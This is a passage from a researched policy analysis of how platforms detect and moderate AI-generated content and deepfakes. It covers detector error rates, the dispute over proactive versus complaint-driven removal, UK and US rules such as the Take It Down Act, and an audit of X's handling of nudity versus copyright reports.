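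### How rarity affects the value of a flag

Suppose a platform receives one million uploads and has a detector that catches 95% of what it looks for and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The table shows the results when the target is common and when it is rare.

| | AI-made files | Unlawful deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uploads | 10% | 0.1% |
| Number of uploads | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 95,000 | 950 |
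| Missed | 5,000 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **91%** | **9%** |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In general, if *p* is the target's share of uploads, *d* the share of targets that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* applies to almost every upload, and false alarms outnumber correct flags.

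The right-hand column makes the generous assumption that software can recognise an unlawful deepfake. If the platform had only an error-free detector of AI origin, it would flag all 100,000 AI-made files, of which just 1,000, or 1%, would be unlawful deepfakes.

If only 9% of flagged files are unlawful deepfakes, the flags are too inaccurate for automatic removal but would be good enough for a review queue. Staff would review 10,940 files instead of a million, and about one in 12 would be an unlawful deepfake, up from one in 1,000. At the five cents per review assumed earlier, this would cost about $550 instead of $50,000. Reviewers would still have to find out whether the person shown had consented.

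A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would also make flags more reliable, with only about 100 false alarms and 90% of deepfake flags correct. A platform could reach a rate that low by acting only when two detectors agree, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two text detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when practically every flag had to be wrong. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two such detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together wrongly flag about 0.01% of human-written texts, but requiring both to agree would also miss more AI text.

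AI-made content is already common enough on some platforms to make flags for origin fairly reliable. At Deezer, where it makes up 44% of uploads, about 99% of the illustrative detector's flags would be right. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that the detection company Pangram scanned more than a million social media posts through its browser extension between April and June 2026. Pangram classed 41% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as fully AI-generated, compared with 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words. At 3%, about a quarter of the illustrative detector's flags would be wrong. Pangram's sample covers only what its users happened to read, but the gap between the two sites is large.

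### How accurate detectors were in 2026

Text detectors have become very good at recognising wholly AI-written prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared trained detectors with general-purpose AI models that received only a document and a prompt. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of wholly AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the general-purpose models did about as well as its product.

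Detection is also becoming cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram at its standard price. At that rate, a platform could use GPT-6.1 Sol to check a million posts of about 750 words, the average length of the test documents, for about $27,000. Most social media posts are shorter.

Results were worse on text that a person had thought out and a model had written or polished, with the best model recognising AI prose in 81% of cases. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar weakness in three commercial detectors. The detectors caught at least 99% of simple AI passages but missed 10% to 18% of a harder set, in which scientific writing was the most difficult. Two of them wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%.

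Accuracy also depends on how a platform defines "AI-generated". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were very rare when only a clear "AI" verdict counted as a detection, but much more common when a "mixed" verdict also counted. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had a high false-alarm rate under some definitions. Detection is therefore harder for a platform with a broad definition, like TikTok, than for one with a narrow definition, like Pixiv.

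Detection is much harder for images. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten detectors that analyse only visual features caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. If 0.1% of images were fake and the rest were genuine photographs, fewer than 4% of the images Gemini flagged would be fake.

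Good scores on older tests did not carry over to this one. One visual detector averaged 95% on eight earlier collections, weighting fakes and photographs equally, but 61% here. At least three quarters of the detectors missed each of 222 fakes, out of 600 in total. In one case, somebody edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

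The collection contains images that fact-checkers, reporters or the images' own creators had documented, so it is not a random sample of uploads. Some of the fakes had been convincing enough to need an investigation, and a platform would probably catch a larger share of everyday AI pictures. But platforms most need a detector for the convincing fakes. Some of the successes also came from background knowledge rather than from the pixels. One general-purpose model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire.

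The accuracy of music detectors varies the most from test to test. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on human recordings and the output of ten generators. Several research models scored above 99% on material like their training data. But most of the research models wrongly flagged more than 40% of 8,672 older human recordings from a different collection. Deezer's published method did best on those recordings, wrongly flagging 5.6%, and scored 98% on the main test. But it missed 37% of human tracks that AI had remixed, and 94% of AI tracks after one kind of alteration to the audio. Liu and colleagues trained this version themselves, so Deezer's own service may perform differently.

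The two commercial products in the test did worse. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of AI tracks, and Resemble AI, whose main business is detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 71% of human-made ones. Researchers are working on some of these weaknesses. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) describes a detector that withstands a type of alteration that sharply reduced an earlier method's accuracy.

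### Content that platforms could already identify

Critics reply that platforms overlook AI-generated content even when it carries marks that identify it without a classifier. In an audit published in March 2026, Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 AI-generated images that Indicator posted there. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, so platforms can evidently read these marks at scale.

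Generators cause some of the failures. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to images made on meta.ai, so Instagram had none to read. But Meta owns both services and sits on C2PA's steering committee, so this is a poor example of a technical limit. In other cases, the platform has the information but does not show it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

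Metadata can also lead to misleading labels. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* reports that platforms sometimes label authentic or lightly edited media as fully AI-generated. This can happen even when the metadata accurately records a small AI edit, if the platform uses the same label for every degree of AI use. Better label wording would solve much of this problem.

Platforms also miss copies of content they already know about. In 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, considered a probably manipulated recording in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians seemed to discuss rigging an election. Euronews (2025) reported that the Board called Meta's failure to automatically label every instance of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable". Matching tools are best at finding copies, so technical limits are a weak defence here.

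Deezer, a much smaller company than Google or Meta, shows that a platform can also look for unmarked AI-generated content at scale. It identifies tens of thousands of AI tracks a day with a tool that its research team took two and a half years to build, according to Michigan Public. However, its circumstances are favourable, because it only needs to establish origin and AI-generated tracks are so common there that most flags should be right. The company also acknowledged in a report that the tool recognises music only from certain generators. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly tag about 950 human tracks a day, though such mistakes are easier to defend when the usual consequence is demotion and the artist can appeal to a person.

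### How much of the delay technical limits explain

Technical limits explain much less of platforms' reactive enforcement on AI-generated text now than they did two years ago. Desai and colleagues tested how often AI models could correctly judge both who came up with a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. A leading model from 2024 got both right 27% of the time, compared with 59% for one from 2025 and about 91% for the best models of late 2026. In 2024, a social network could reasonably have said that it had no dependable way to find AI-written posts. LinkedIn's move to classifiers in July 2026 is consistent with this improvement, but its members' complaints about AI slop explain the timing at least as well.

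The case for waiting is stronger for unmarked images. A platform that automatically removed whatever today's image detectors flag would delete many genuine photographs and leave up a large share of the most convincing fakes. Fact-checkers and the people in the pictures often have information that the software lacks, such as where the original photograph is.

Technical limits matter most for new items that may be unlawful, such as a cloned voice, a sexual deepfake or a melody close to an existing one. No current tool can establish consent or fair use from the file, and some of these cases are hard even for a judge. Platforms therefore have good reason not to decide automatically at upload, but less reason to wait for a complaint, because they can ask for information they cannot detect, as Valve does with game developers. A streaming service could ask a distributor for proof of a singer's consent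 once a track with a suspiciously familiar voice enters its charts. Few songs chart, so staff could do this by hand.

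## The dispute over whether platforms should wait for complaints

Whether platforms should wait for complaints is a separate question from why they do. People who defend waiting tend to have copyright or satire in mind, where a platform can easily mistake lawful material for unlawful, while people who want platforms to act before a complaint more often have sexual deepfakes in mind, where a day's delay can do lasting damage. These different examples explain some of the dispute, but the two sides also disagree about who should look for unlawful material and who should bear the consequences of mistakes.

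### The case for waiting

The oldest argument for waiting is that complainants know things the platform does not. Universal Music sued Veoh, a video site, without first reporting any specific video. It argued that Veoh should have searched for other material by the artists named in notices from the recording industry's trade body. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners* (2013), writing that copyright holders "know precisely what materials they own", while Veoh could not readily tell. A search by name would also have caught lawful videos, since Sony BMG had licensed Veoh to show its videos by Britney Spears, whose songs Universal partly owned.

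People may know that they own a song, or that they never agreed to a picture, without knowing that somebody has uploaded it. A platform could also check with the uploader before publication, as the EU's top court required of the marketplace in *Russmedia*. Daphne Keller, who directs a Stanford program on platform regulation, warns in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) that the ruling gives platforms a reason to remove "far more lawful expression". Uploaders can also lie, and identity checks end the anonymity that some lawful speakers need. Complainants are still often the best source of facts, but that is a weak reason to make them find every upload themselves.

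Keller also thinks private companies are badly placed to settle open legal questions. Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018) quotes her argument that if legislatures and courts leave the rules unclear, nobody can reasonably expect platforms to do much better. This is persuasive for a song in a cloned voice, whose legality may depend on where the singer sues, but less so for a realistic sexual deepfake of a private person, where the law is clearer and the main uncertainty is usually whether that person consented.

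Waiting for complaints also leaves the decision, in practice, to the complainant rather than a judge. In comments published with Miers's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman lists what a platform would have to do within the Act's 48 hours. It must find the item, establish whether it is an intimate image of the complainant and whether she consented, consider whether the First Amendment protects it, and then do the same for every copy. Removing the item without examining it is much easier. Goldman calls the result a "heckler's veto", meaning that anyone who dislikes a post can have it taken down. He would rather have courts decide and accepts that they are slow and expensive, but a ruling months from now is little help to someone whose fake nude is spreading today.

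Civil-liberties groups worry most about lawful speech, since platforms usually face less legal risk if they remove content. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, criticised the NO FAKES Act on these grounds. Under the bill as EFF described it in January 2025, a platform that received a notice would have to remove every instance of the unauthorised replica or risk $5,000 for each copy. A speaker who contested the removal would have 14 days to go to court, whereas under the DMCA the complainant has to sue. Miers fears that the Take It Down Act will lead platforms to remove a shirtless trans person's account of surgery and political satire such as an AI-generated video of Donald Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet.

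Most of these examples concern hasty removal after a complaint, so they support checking complaints carefully but do not show that waiting for complaints is safer than searching. A more direct objection to searching is that an upload filter acts before anyone has seen the post. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, explains that restrictions imposed before publication receive "the most careful scrutiny" under European human rights law. Yet Vargas also quotes the European Court of Human Rights as finding some later moderation or automatic filtering "desirable" for clearly unlawful comments, even if nobody has reported them. Miers raises a privacy concern, pointing out that a service with end-to-end encryption cannot see its users' messages and may weaken the encryption if it is legally expected to find banned images in them.

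Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, reject the assumption that moderation only reduces speech. Victims of intimate-image abuse and stalking often withdraw from life online and offline, so removing the abuse can help them speak again. But the speech regained may not outweigh the lawful speech that a particular filter removes by mistake.

The last argument for waiting is about cost. Goldman blames the DMCA's procedure for concentrating the industry, because large companies can handle notices more cheaply. A search duty could have the same effect. If a filter cost $1 million a year, it would add one cent per upload for a platform with 100 million uploads and a dollar per upload for a platform with one million. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, considers this "a fair point" but does not think it justifies leaving small sites alone.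 In *How to Fix Section 230* (2023), she gives the example of Anon-IB, a site that probably has few employees and has tormented "thousands upon thousands of women and girls", so an exemption based only on size would spare some of the worst sites.

### The case for acting first

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, argues that an intimate image does harm for every minute it stays online. How much of the harm a complaint can still prevent depends on how fast the item spreads. Suppose that an upload's daily views halve every *T* days. If the platform removes it after *t* days, the share of its eventual views that has already happened is:

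1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*)

If a victim finds a video after one day and the platform takes another two to remove it, then *t* is three. By then, 87.5% of the eventual audience has seen a video whose views halve daily, compared with only 6.7% for one whose views halve every 30 days. Views are an imperfect measure of harm, since one employer who finds the video years later may do more damage than a thousand strangers. That possibility makes late removal more valuable than the formula implies.

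Victims also have to find the material. For *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* (2026), STV News interviewed Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious and, the women say, took images. Watts describes other women who learn of such abuse later and think, "I need to start trawling the internet for pictures of me". Some never learn that images exist, so they cannot complain. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) accepts that reporting is "undeniably burdensome", but argues that it may be the only way a platform can be certain that an image is not lawful, consensual pornography. This is a strong objection to removing every sexual image on sight, but a weaker reason to make the same woman report the same picture to 20 sites.

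Artists and performers complain about a similar burden. In autumn 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, and users soon made unauthorised videos, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking drugs. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to MPR News (2025). Charles Rivkin, chairman of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement on Sora was OpenAI's responsibility, not the rights holders'.

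OpenAI supplied the video generator, so its responsibility for Sora does not automatically extend to a site where someone reposts a video. The members of Rivkin's trade group also include Disney and Netflix, which can afford to look for copies. The argument against waiting for complaints works better for someone like Matty Burnham, the watercolour artist who found fake profiles selling AI versions of his paintings. Even a willing host would need Burnham to identify his paintings, but he could do that once instead of searching for each new copy.

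The remaining argument is that platforms profit from abuse while other people bear the harm. Citron writes that victims lose jobs, friends and the confidence to speak, while sites earn advertising money from the pages that carry the abuse. Sites therefore have too little reason to prevent these losses. Her clearest examples are the thousands of sites that solicit abusive images, and she would deny them Section 230's protection altogether. The argument is less decisive for a general platform that earns very little from any one unlawful post. A law could address unearned profit by making the platform pay it to the victim. It could instead address uncompensated harm by making the platform pay damages, and let the platform decide whether searching for unlawful posts or answering complaints faster would reduce those damages more.

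### Duties limited to certain categories

Citron's position has moved toward the middle. In 2017, she and Benjamin Wittes proposed that a platform keep Section 230's main protection only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of any kind. By 2023, she had narrowed the proposal to intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyber harassment. She had learned from FOSTA, a 2018 law on online sex trafficking, that vague liability can lead platforms to overreact.

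Britain has adopted a search duty for one of these categories, intimate images shared without consent. The communications regulator Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching to find them. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) covers services at high risk of this abuse if they are mainly for pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly British users. It also covers large services at medium risk. The measure therefore applies to high-risk pornography sites of any size, but usually not to small hobby forums. It applies only to content that people share publicly, which avoids much of the problem with encrypted messages.

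The measure took effect on September 30, 2026. Services may use other methods if those work. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and was investigating two pornography providers, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services had started blocking British visitors, which leaves the images online for everyone else.

US law has no equivalent duty, even for sexual images of children. Techdirt explains that a platform must report such images once it becomes aware of them, but that the law explicitly does not require it to look for them, for constitutional reasons. One difficulty is that a company searching on government orders may count as the government's agent, and a court could then reject any evidence it finds because the search had no warrant.

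### Keeping removed items down

Under a staydown duty, the victim makes the first report and the platform must find copies. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised in the UK government's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours* (2026) that "you report once and you're protected everywhere". Ofcom recommends StopNCII.org, a system run by the British charity SWGfL, as a benchmark. A person creates a hash of an image on their own device, and only the hash goes to participating platforms, as SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* explains. Someone who fears that a former partner will post a picture can do this in advance, so the system can block even the first upload.

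The British measure cannot help people who do not have the image. Watts objects that it leaves out women whose partners drugged and filmed them. Generative AI creates another gap, because an abuser can quickly make many different fakes of the same person, and the victim may have to report each one.

The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies of a reported image. Miers calls this "a soft monitoring mandate" because a platform has to scan its service to find them. Goldman adds that a copy may appear in a different context, such as a still in a documentary, which could change the analysis. The rule is safest when someone has properly checked the first report, because acting on a false one repeats the mistake for every copy across the site.

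### Trusted complainants

Platforms can reduce that risk by treating complaints differently according to who checked them. Ofcom distinguishes between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is verified if someone established that the image was abusive when adding it to the database. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should treat the match only as a reason for suspicion and review it. If the platform has enough confidence in the technology, it may automatically remove later matches and any matches with verified hashes. Staff should still review an appropriate share of matches, and the platform should have incorrect hashes removed from the database.

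The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same principle to organisations. National regulators can name expert bodies as "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must handle first, and can withdraw the status from a body that sends too many poor notices. These bodies can take a lot of work off victims. SWGfL's helpline reported 20,841 intimate images for removal in 2025, up from 15,518 the year before, and puts the removal rate at 94%. But this only helps people who know of a suitable organisation, and a musician without a label, for example, may still wait in the ordinary queue.

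Platforms could also handle complaints better without having to search for prohibited content themselves. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, notes that some sites make victims open an account before they can report an image. She wants plain rules, reporting forms that do not require victims to look at the image again, and more openness about how platforms respond. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part III* argues that the Act should have included an enforceable duty to restore lawful posts that are taken down. These changes would help both victims and people whose lawful posts are removed, but they would not address harm that happens before anyone complains.

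### Liability for poor systems

A regulator can instead judge how well a platform's whole system works and accept that the system will miss some items. Keller (2020), in *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability*, sees advantages in this approach. A court usually hears only from the complainant and the platform, while a regulator can also consider users whose lawful posts a filter might remove and small competitors that cannot afford one.

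Her main worry is how such a duty would affect ordinary lawsuits over single posts. A plaintiff could argue that a platform that filters and reviews uploads knows about and controls what it carries. The platform would reply that the law made it filter. A ruling for the plaintiff would make the platform liable under one law for obeying another, while a ruling for the platform would deprive victims of an argument that has worked before, as in the Estonian case *Delfi*, where a news site's filter for hateful words counted against it. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act has since settled part of this for the EU by providing that a host does not lose its liability exemption merely by taking steps that the law requires.

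Keller predicted that legislators would avoid saying what a duty of care meant for such lawsuits. If they did, her best guess was that they would make the duty a condition of immunity without working out the details. The Deepfake Liability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in December 2025, would impose such a condition. To keep Section 230's protection, platforms would have to take basic steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, investigate credible complaints and remove the content that victims identify, according to Deseret News' *Reps. Maloy and Auchincloss introduce Deepfake Liability Act* (2025). Jake Auchincloss, one of its sponsors, wants platforms to be proactive instead of "reactive". Deseret News reports that Citron supports the bill.

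The duty of care that Citron proposed in 2023 is less proactive than that suggests. It would require platforms to:

- give people a way to report abuse;
- have a process for handling reports;
- try to stop the abuse from recurring;
- keep records that help victims identify abusers;
- remove intimate images shared without consent;
- remove content that a court has found unlawful.

Because most of these duties begin with a complaint or a ruling, Citron and Goldman disagree less about searching than about who should bear the harm from errors. Citron accepts that some platforms would remove lawful posts on request, and calls this heckler's veto "a risk worth taking". She would also let more lawsuits go ahead. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after someone impersonated him there and posted nude images of him. He said Grindr had received more than 100 emails about it, but the court dismissed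 the case under Section 230. Under Citron's proposal, a jury would decide whether Grindr had taken the required steps, so even platforms that had taken them would sometimes have to pay lawyers to prove it.

### The facts in dispute

A simple comparison shows which facts would narrow the disagreement. Suppose that a search finds an unlawful item that would do harm *H* if it stayed up. Let *b* be the share of that harm that happens before a complaint leads to removal, or 100% if nobody ever complains. For each such item, the search also removes *k* lawful ones that waiting would have left up, and each wrong removal does harm *W*. Leaving aside the cost of the search itself, it does more good than harm if:

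*b* × *H* > *k* × *W*

The table shows how many times worse an unlawful item must be than a wrong removal for the search to be worthwhile. The shares of harm come from the two invented videos above. The first row uses the earlier example of a detector that looks for rare deepfakes without human review. The second row uses a hypothetical method that is much more precise.

| Lawful items removed per unlawful one | 87.5% of harm comes first | 6.7% of harm comes first |
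|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 12 times | 157 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11 times | 1.5 times |

With the imprecise detector, someone could reasonably oppose automatic removal even for harmful content that spreads quickly. With the precise method, the search is easy to defend in either column if an unlawful item does at least somewhat more harm than a wrong removal. Citron and Goldman could still disagree about how to compare those harms, but researchers could measure the error rates of filters and complaints, and the share of harm that occurs before notice.

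Platforms hold much of the necessary data. Techdirt wants them to publish how many Take It Down requests they receive, reject and later reverse, and how long removal takes. Its list omits how many people saw each image before the request arrived, which would be the most direct evidence of how much harm happens before a complaint.

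## Whether enforcement follows legal exposure

Platforms publish little about why they act on some items and leave others up, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what platforms do. If enforcement follows legal exposure, a platform should respond faster to a complaint that could cost it money in court than to a similar one that could not, and its behaviour should change when a law or ruling changes that risk. Researchers have compared two kinds of complaint on X. The evidence on changes in risk is more limited, but the Take It Down Act, the *Cox* ruling and the history of Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating AI models, each offer some.

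### How to show selective enforcement

Selective enforcement means enforcing a rule against some violations but not against comparable ones. To show it, a researcher needs evidence that the platform treated such violations differently and a count of the violations in each group, which accusations of favouritism usually lack.

Removal counts don't show whether a site favours celebrities over private people unless we also know how many deepfakes of each group users posted. Suppose that in one month a video site removes 900 deepfakes of celebrities and 100 of private people. If users posted 1,800 deepfakes of celebrities and 110 of private people, the site removed 50% of the celebrity deepfakes and 91% of the others. If users instead posted 10,000 deepfakes of private people, it removed only 1% of them.

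Counting what is still online has the opposite weakness, because it misses what the platform has taken down. An audit avoids both problems. Researchers post the violations themselves, so they know how many there are, and then track how the platform responds. But planted posts may not closely resemble real ones, and ethical limits keep the samples small.

When a platform enforces reactively, it is fair to compare only the items that somebody has reported. A site that acts on every report, and only on reports, will leave many violations up, but it treats all complainants alike.

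### The audit of X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether X handled the same picture differently depending on which form a complainant used. They generated nude images of five invented women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none of the faces matched a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, with hashtags such as #porn, for a total of 50 posts.

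Five more accounts, each posing as one of the women, then reported the posts. For 25 posts they used X's copyright form and wrote that the woman owned the photo. For the other 25 they used its form for non-consensual nudity and wrote that the photo showed her. In all 50 reports, they also wrote that she did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
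|---|---|---|
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | Still up after three weeks |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Notice to the posting account | An email with the full report | None |

X's policy called for immediately and permanently suspending the original poster of a non-consensual nude. X did not penalize the five accounts reported under that policy, but it suspended the five reported for copyright infringement.

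The audit compares two rules applied to the same pictures, so it does not show selective enforcement of a single rule. This comparison suits the legal question because the legal basis of the complaint changes while the pictures stay the same. At the time, no federal law required X to remove a non-consensual nude, and Section 230 protected it from most lawsuits over one. But X could have lost its safe harbor from copyright liability if it ignored a valid copyright notice.

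The other explanations do not fit this result well. X could not claim it had missed the images, since each report included a link. The posts drew about eight views each in three weeks, so X earned next to nothing from leaving them up. X did avoid the work of handling 25 nudity reports, but it did that work for the copyright reports. Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, said in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies".

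The researchers waited between 10 and 19 days before reporting the images, partly to see whether X would find them unprompted, and X removed none in that time. Technical limits are a fair defence here, because X allows consensual nudity and software cannot determine consent from a picture.

X removed all 25 AI-generated pictures reported for copyright infringement, but this record is less admirable than it looks. Given the US Copyright Office's view of prompting, quite possibly nobody owned the pictures. During a pretest, X had answered a very brief copyright notice by asking for more information, and the researchers then wrote a longer one. X's staff or software evidently checked whether a notice was complete, but gave no sign of checking whether the claim was sound.

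#### How much weight the audit can bear

Fifty posts is a small sample, and the removals were not independent. X took down all the copyright-reported images of each woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals look more like five decisions. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If X had removed five of the ten batches for reasons unrelated to the reporting form, the probability that all five were copyright batches would be 1 in 252.

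The difference in paperwork is a bigger worry. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal acknowledgement. The nudity form required none of these, but it did require official identification, which an invented woman cannot have. If X set the nudity reports aside because they lacked valid ID, a real victim with a passport might have had more success. However, X never asked for better identification, though it had asked for more detail about the thin copyright notice. The audit is therefore good evidence that X neglected the nudity reports and somewhat weaker evidence of why.

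The audit also covers only one platform, X, in 2024, after its owner had loosened moderation. The accounts that posted the images were one to two weeks old when the reporting began, and hardly anyone saw the posts. A picture that spread quickly might have drawn more reports and a faster response. All five invented women were white and apparently in their twenties or thirties, so the audit cannot show whether X treats other people's reports differently.

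X may have been fast on copyright because it had practice. It received more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, and a company with enough staff to handle that many may process 25 more without anyone thinking about a lawsuit. Practice probably explains the individual decisions, but X built its process for handling notices because section 512 makes its legal protection depend on having one, so legal exposure still explains the speed indirectly.

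### The Take It Down Act

Congress has given some nudity reports legal force, which offers a test of whether platforms respond. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to provide a clear way to request the removal of non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-made. They must remove the imagery and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

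For a company within the FTC's reach, that penalty is large compared with the cost of handling a complaint. If handling one costs $5, as in the earlier example, answering it costs less than ignoring it whenever the chance of a penalty exceeds about 1 in 10,600. That chance depends on the FTC, because a victim whose platform misses the Act's deadline has to report it to the agency and hope that it acts, whereas a copyright owner can sue a platform herself.

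Platforms did build the reporting forms. Indicator checked 16 apps and sites three times between May 12 and May 19, and by the deadline it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. The FTC's chairman had sent reminder letters to Apple and 14 other large companies the week before. The forms were often awkward. Bluesky's required an account, and Snapchat's had no option specific to deepfakes. X, which had ignored every nudity report in the audit, now had an in-app option that names the Act.

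The timing supports the legal explanation. Companies had a year to prepare, and Roblox told Indicator that its direct reporting tool would start on May 19 itself. The revenue view does not predict a change on that day. But Meta said it had already complied for several months, and in 2021 some platforms joined a voluntary scheme for removing such images, long before any federal duty existed.

Indicator looked for forms but did not test whether platforms removed anything. Nobody appears to have repeated the X audit since the Act took effect. Doing so would be the most direct test available, because it would use the same platform and the same kind of picture under a different law. Any change in the results might not be due to the Act alone, since X has also faced a scandal over sexualised images from its own chatbot, Grok, which might have changed its practice. Researchers would also need volunteers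 willing to report images of themselves instead of invented victims, because a valid request must come from the person in the picture or her agent.

Platforms' own figures could fill part of the gap, but the Act does not require them to publish any. Techdirt suggested in May that it would be reasonable to expect the first figures at the end of 2026, but doubted that a platform would disclose an average removal time above 48 hours. The campaigners in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) also worry about the lack of openness, and expect that somebody will have to take companies to court before the law works properly.

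#### Enforcement so far

The day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still told victims how to complain about a missed deadline. By early December, the agency did not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act.

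Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected politically uneven enforcement, in which platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, might face few consequences while more vulnerable companies hurried to look compliant. The lack of a case against X does not yet support her prediction, since other large platforms seem not to have faced cases either. Her argument is still useful because simple measures of legal exposure can count penalties that an agency will never seek from a particular company, which add nothing to that company's risk.

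Specialist sites are a harder case for the legal explanation. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after the House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites, shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The paper tracks weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other forums that also carried such material, which it leaves unnamed.

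The researchers used posts in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without the vote and the closure. This method works if the two kinds of posts moved together before the vote. Afterward, deepfake activity on all three forums stayed at or above the estimate, and the researchers found no evidence of takedowns.

It is hard to know how much of the increase the two events caused. On one forum, activity began to rise before the vote, and users who had lost MrDeepfakes may have moved to these forums. The data also end almost eight months before the removal duty began, so they show how the forums behaved after Congress made publication a crime but before it required platforms to answer removal requests. Still, the new legal risk did not lead these forums to clean up. Such sites attract users because they carry this material, and an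 operator who hides or works abroad may reasonably expect never to pay a fine.

In June 2026, the US Justice Department took the more forceful step of seizing websites that carried fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported. Authorities can seize a site's domain without its operator's cooperation, so seizure is a remedy for the companies least likely to respond to fines.

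### Conduct since *Cox*

The *Cox* ruling of March 2026 lowered legal exposure by narrowing liability for users' copyright infringement. If platforms answer copyright notices only because they fear lawsuits, some should have become slower or more selective since then. No published data appear to show whether they have.

A useful comparison would cover the same months of 2025 and 2026 and give the number of notices each platform received, the share it accepted and how long it took to process them. Total removals would not be enough, because a fall from 100,000 to 80,000 could mean that a platform had rejected more notices or that rights holders had sent fewer.

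The ruling left hosts with legal reasons to answer notices, so the legal explanation predicts that they will mostly carry on as before, and even good data might show little change. Access providers, which store no copies, would offer a better test. Cox disconnected a few dozen repeat infringers while it believed it might be liable for their infringement. If providers like Cox have now stopped disconnecting anyone, that would be fairly strong evidence that fear of liability drove even their modest efforts.

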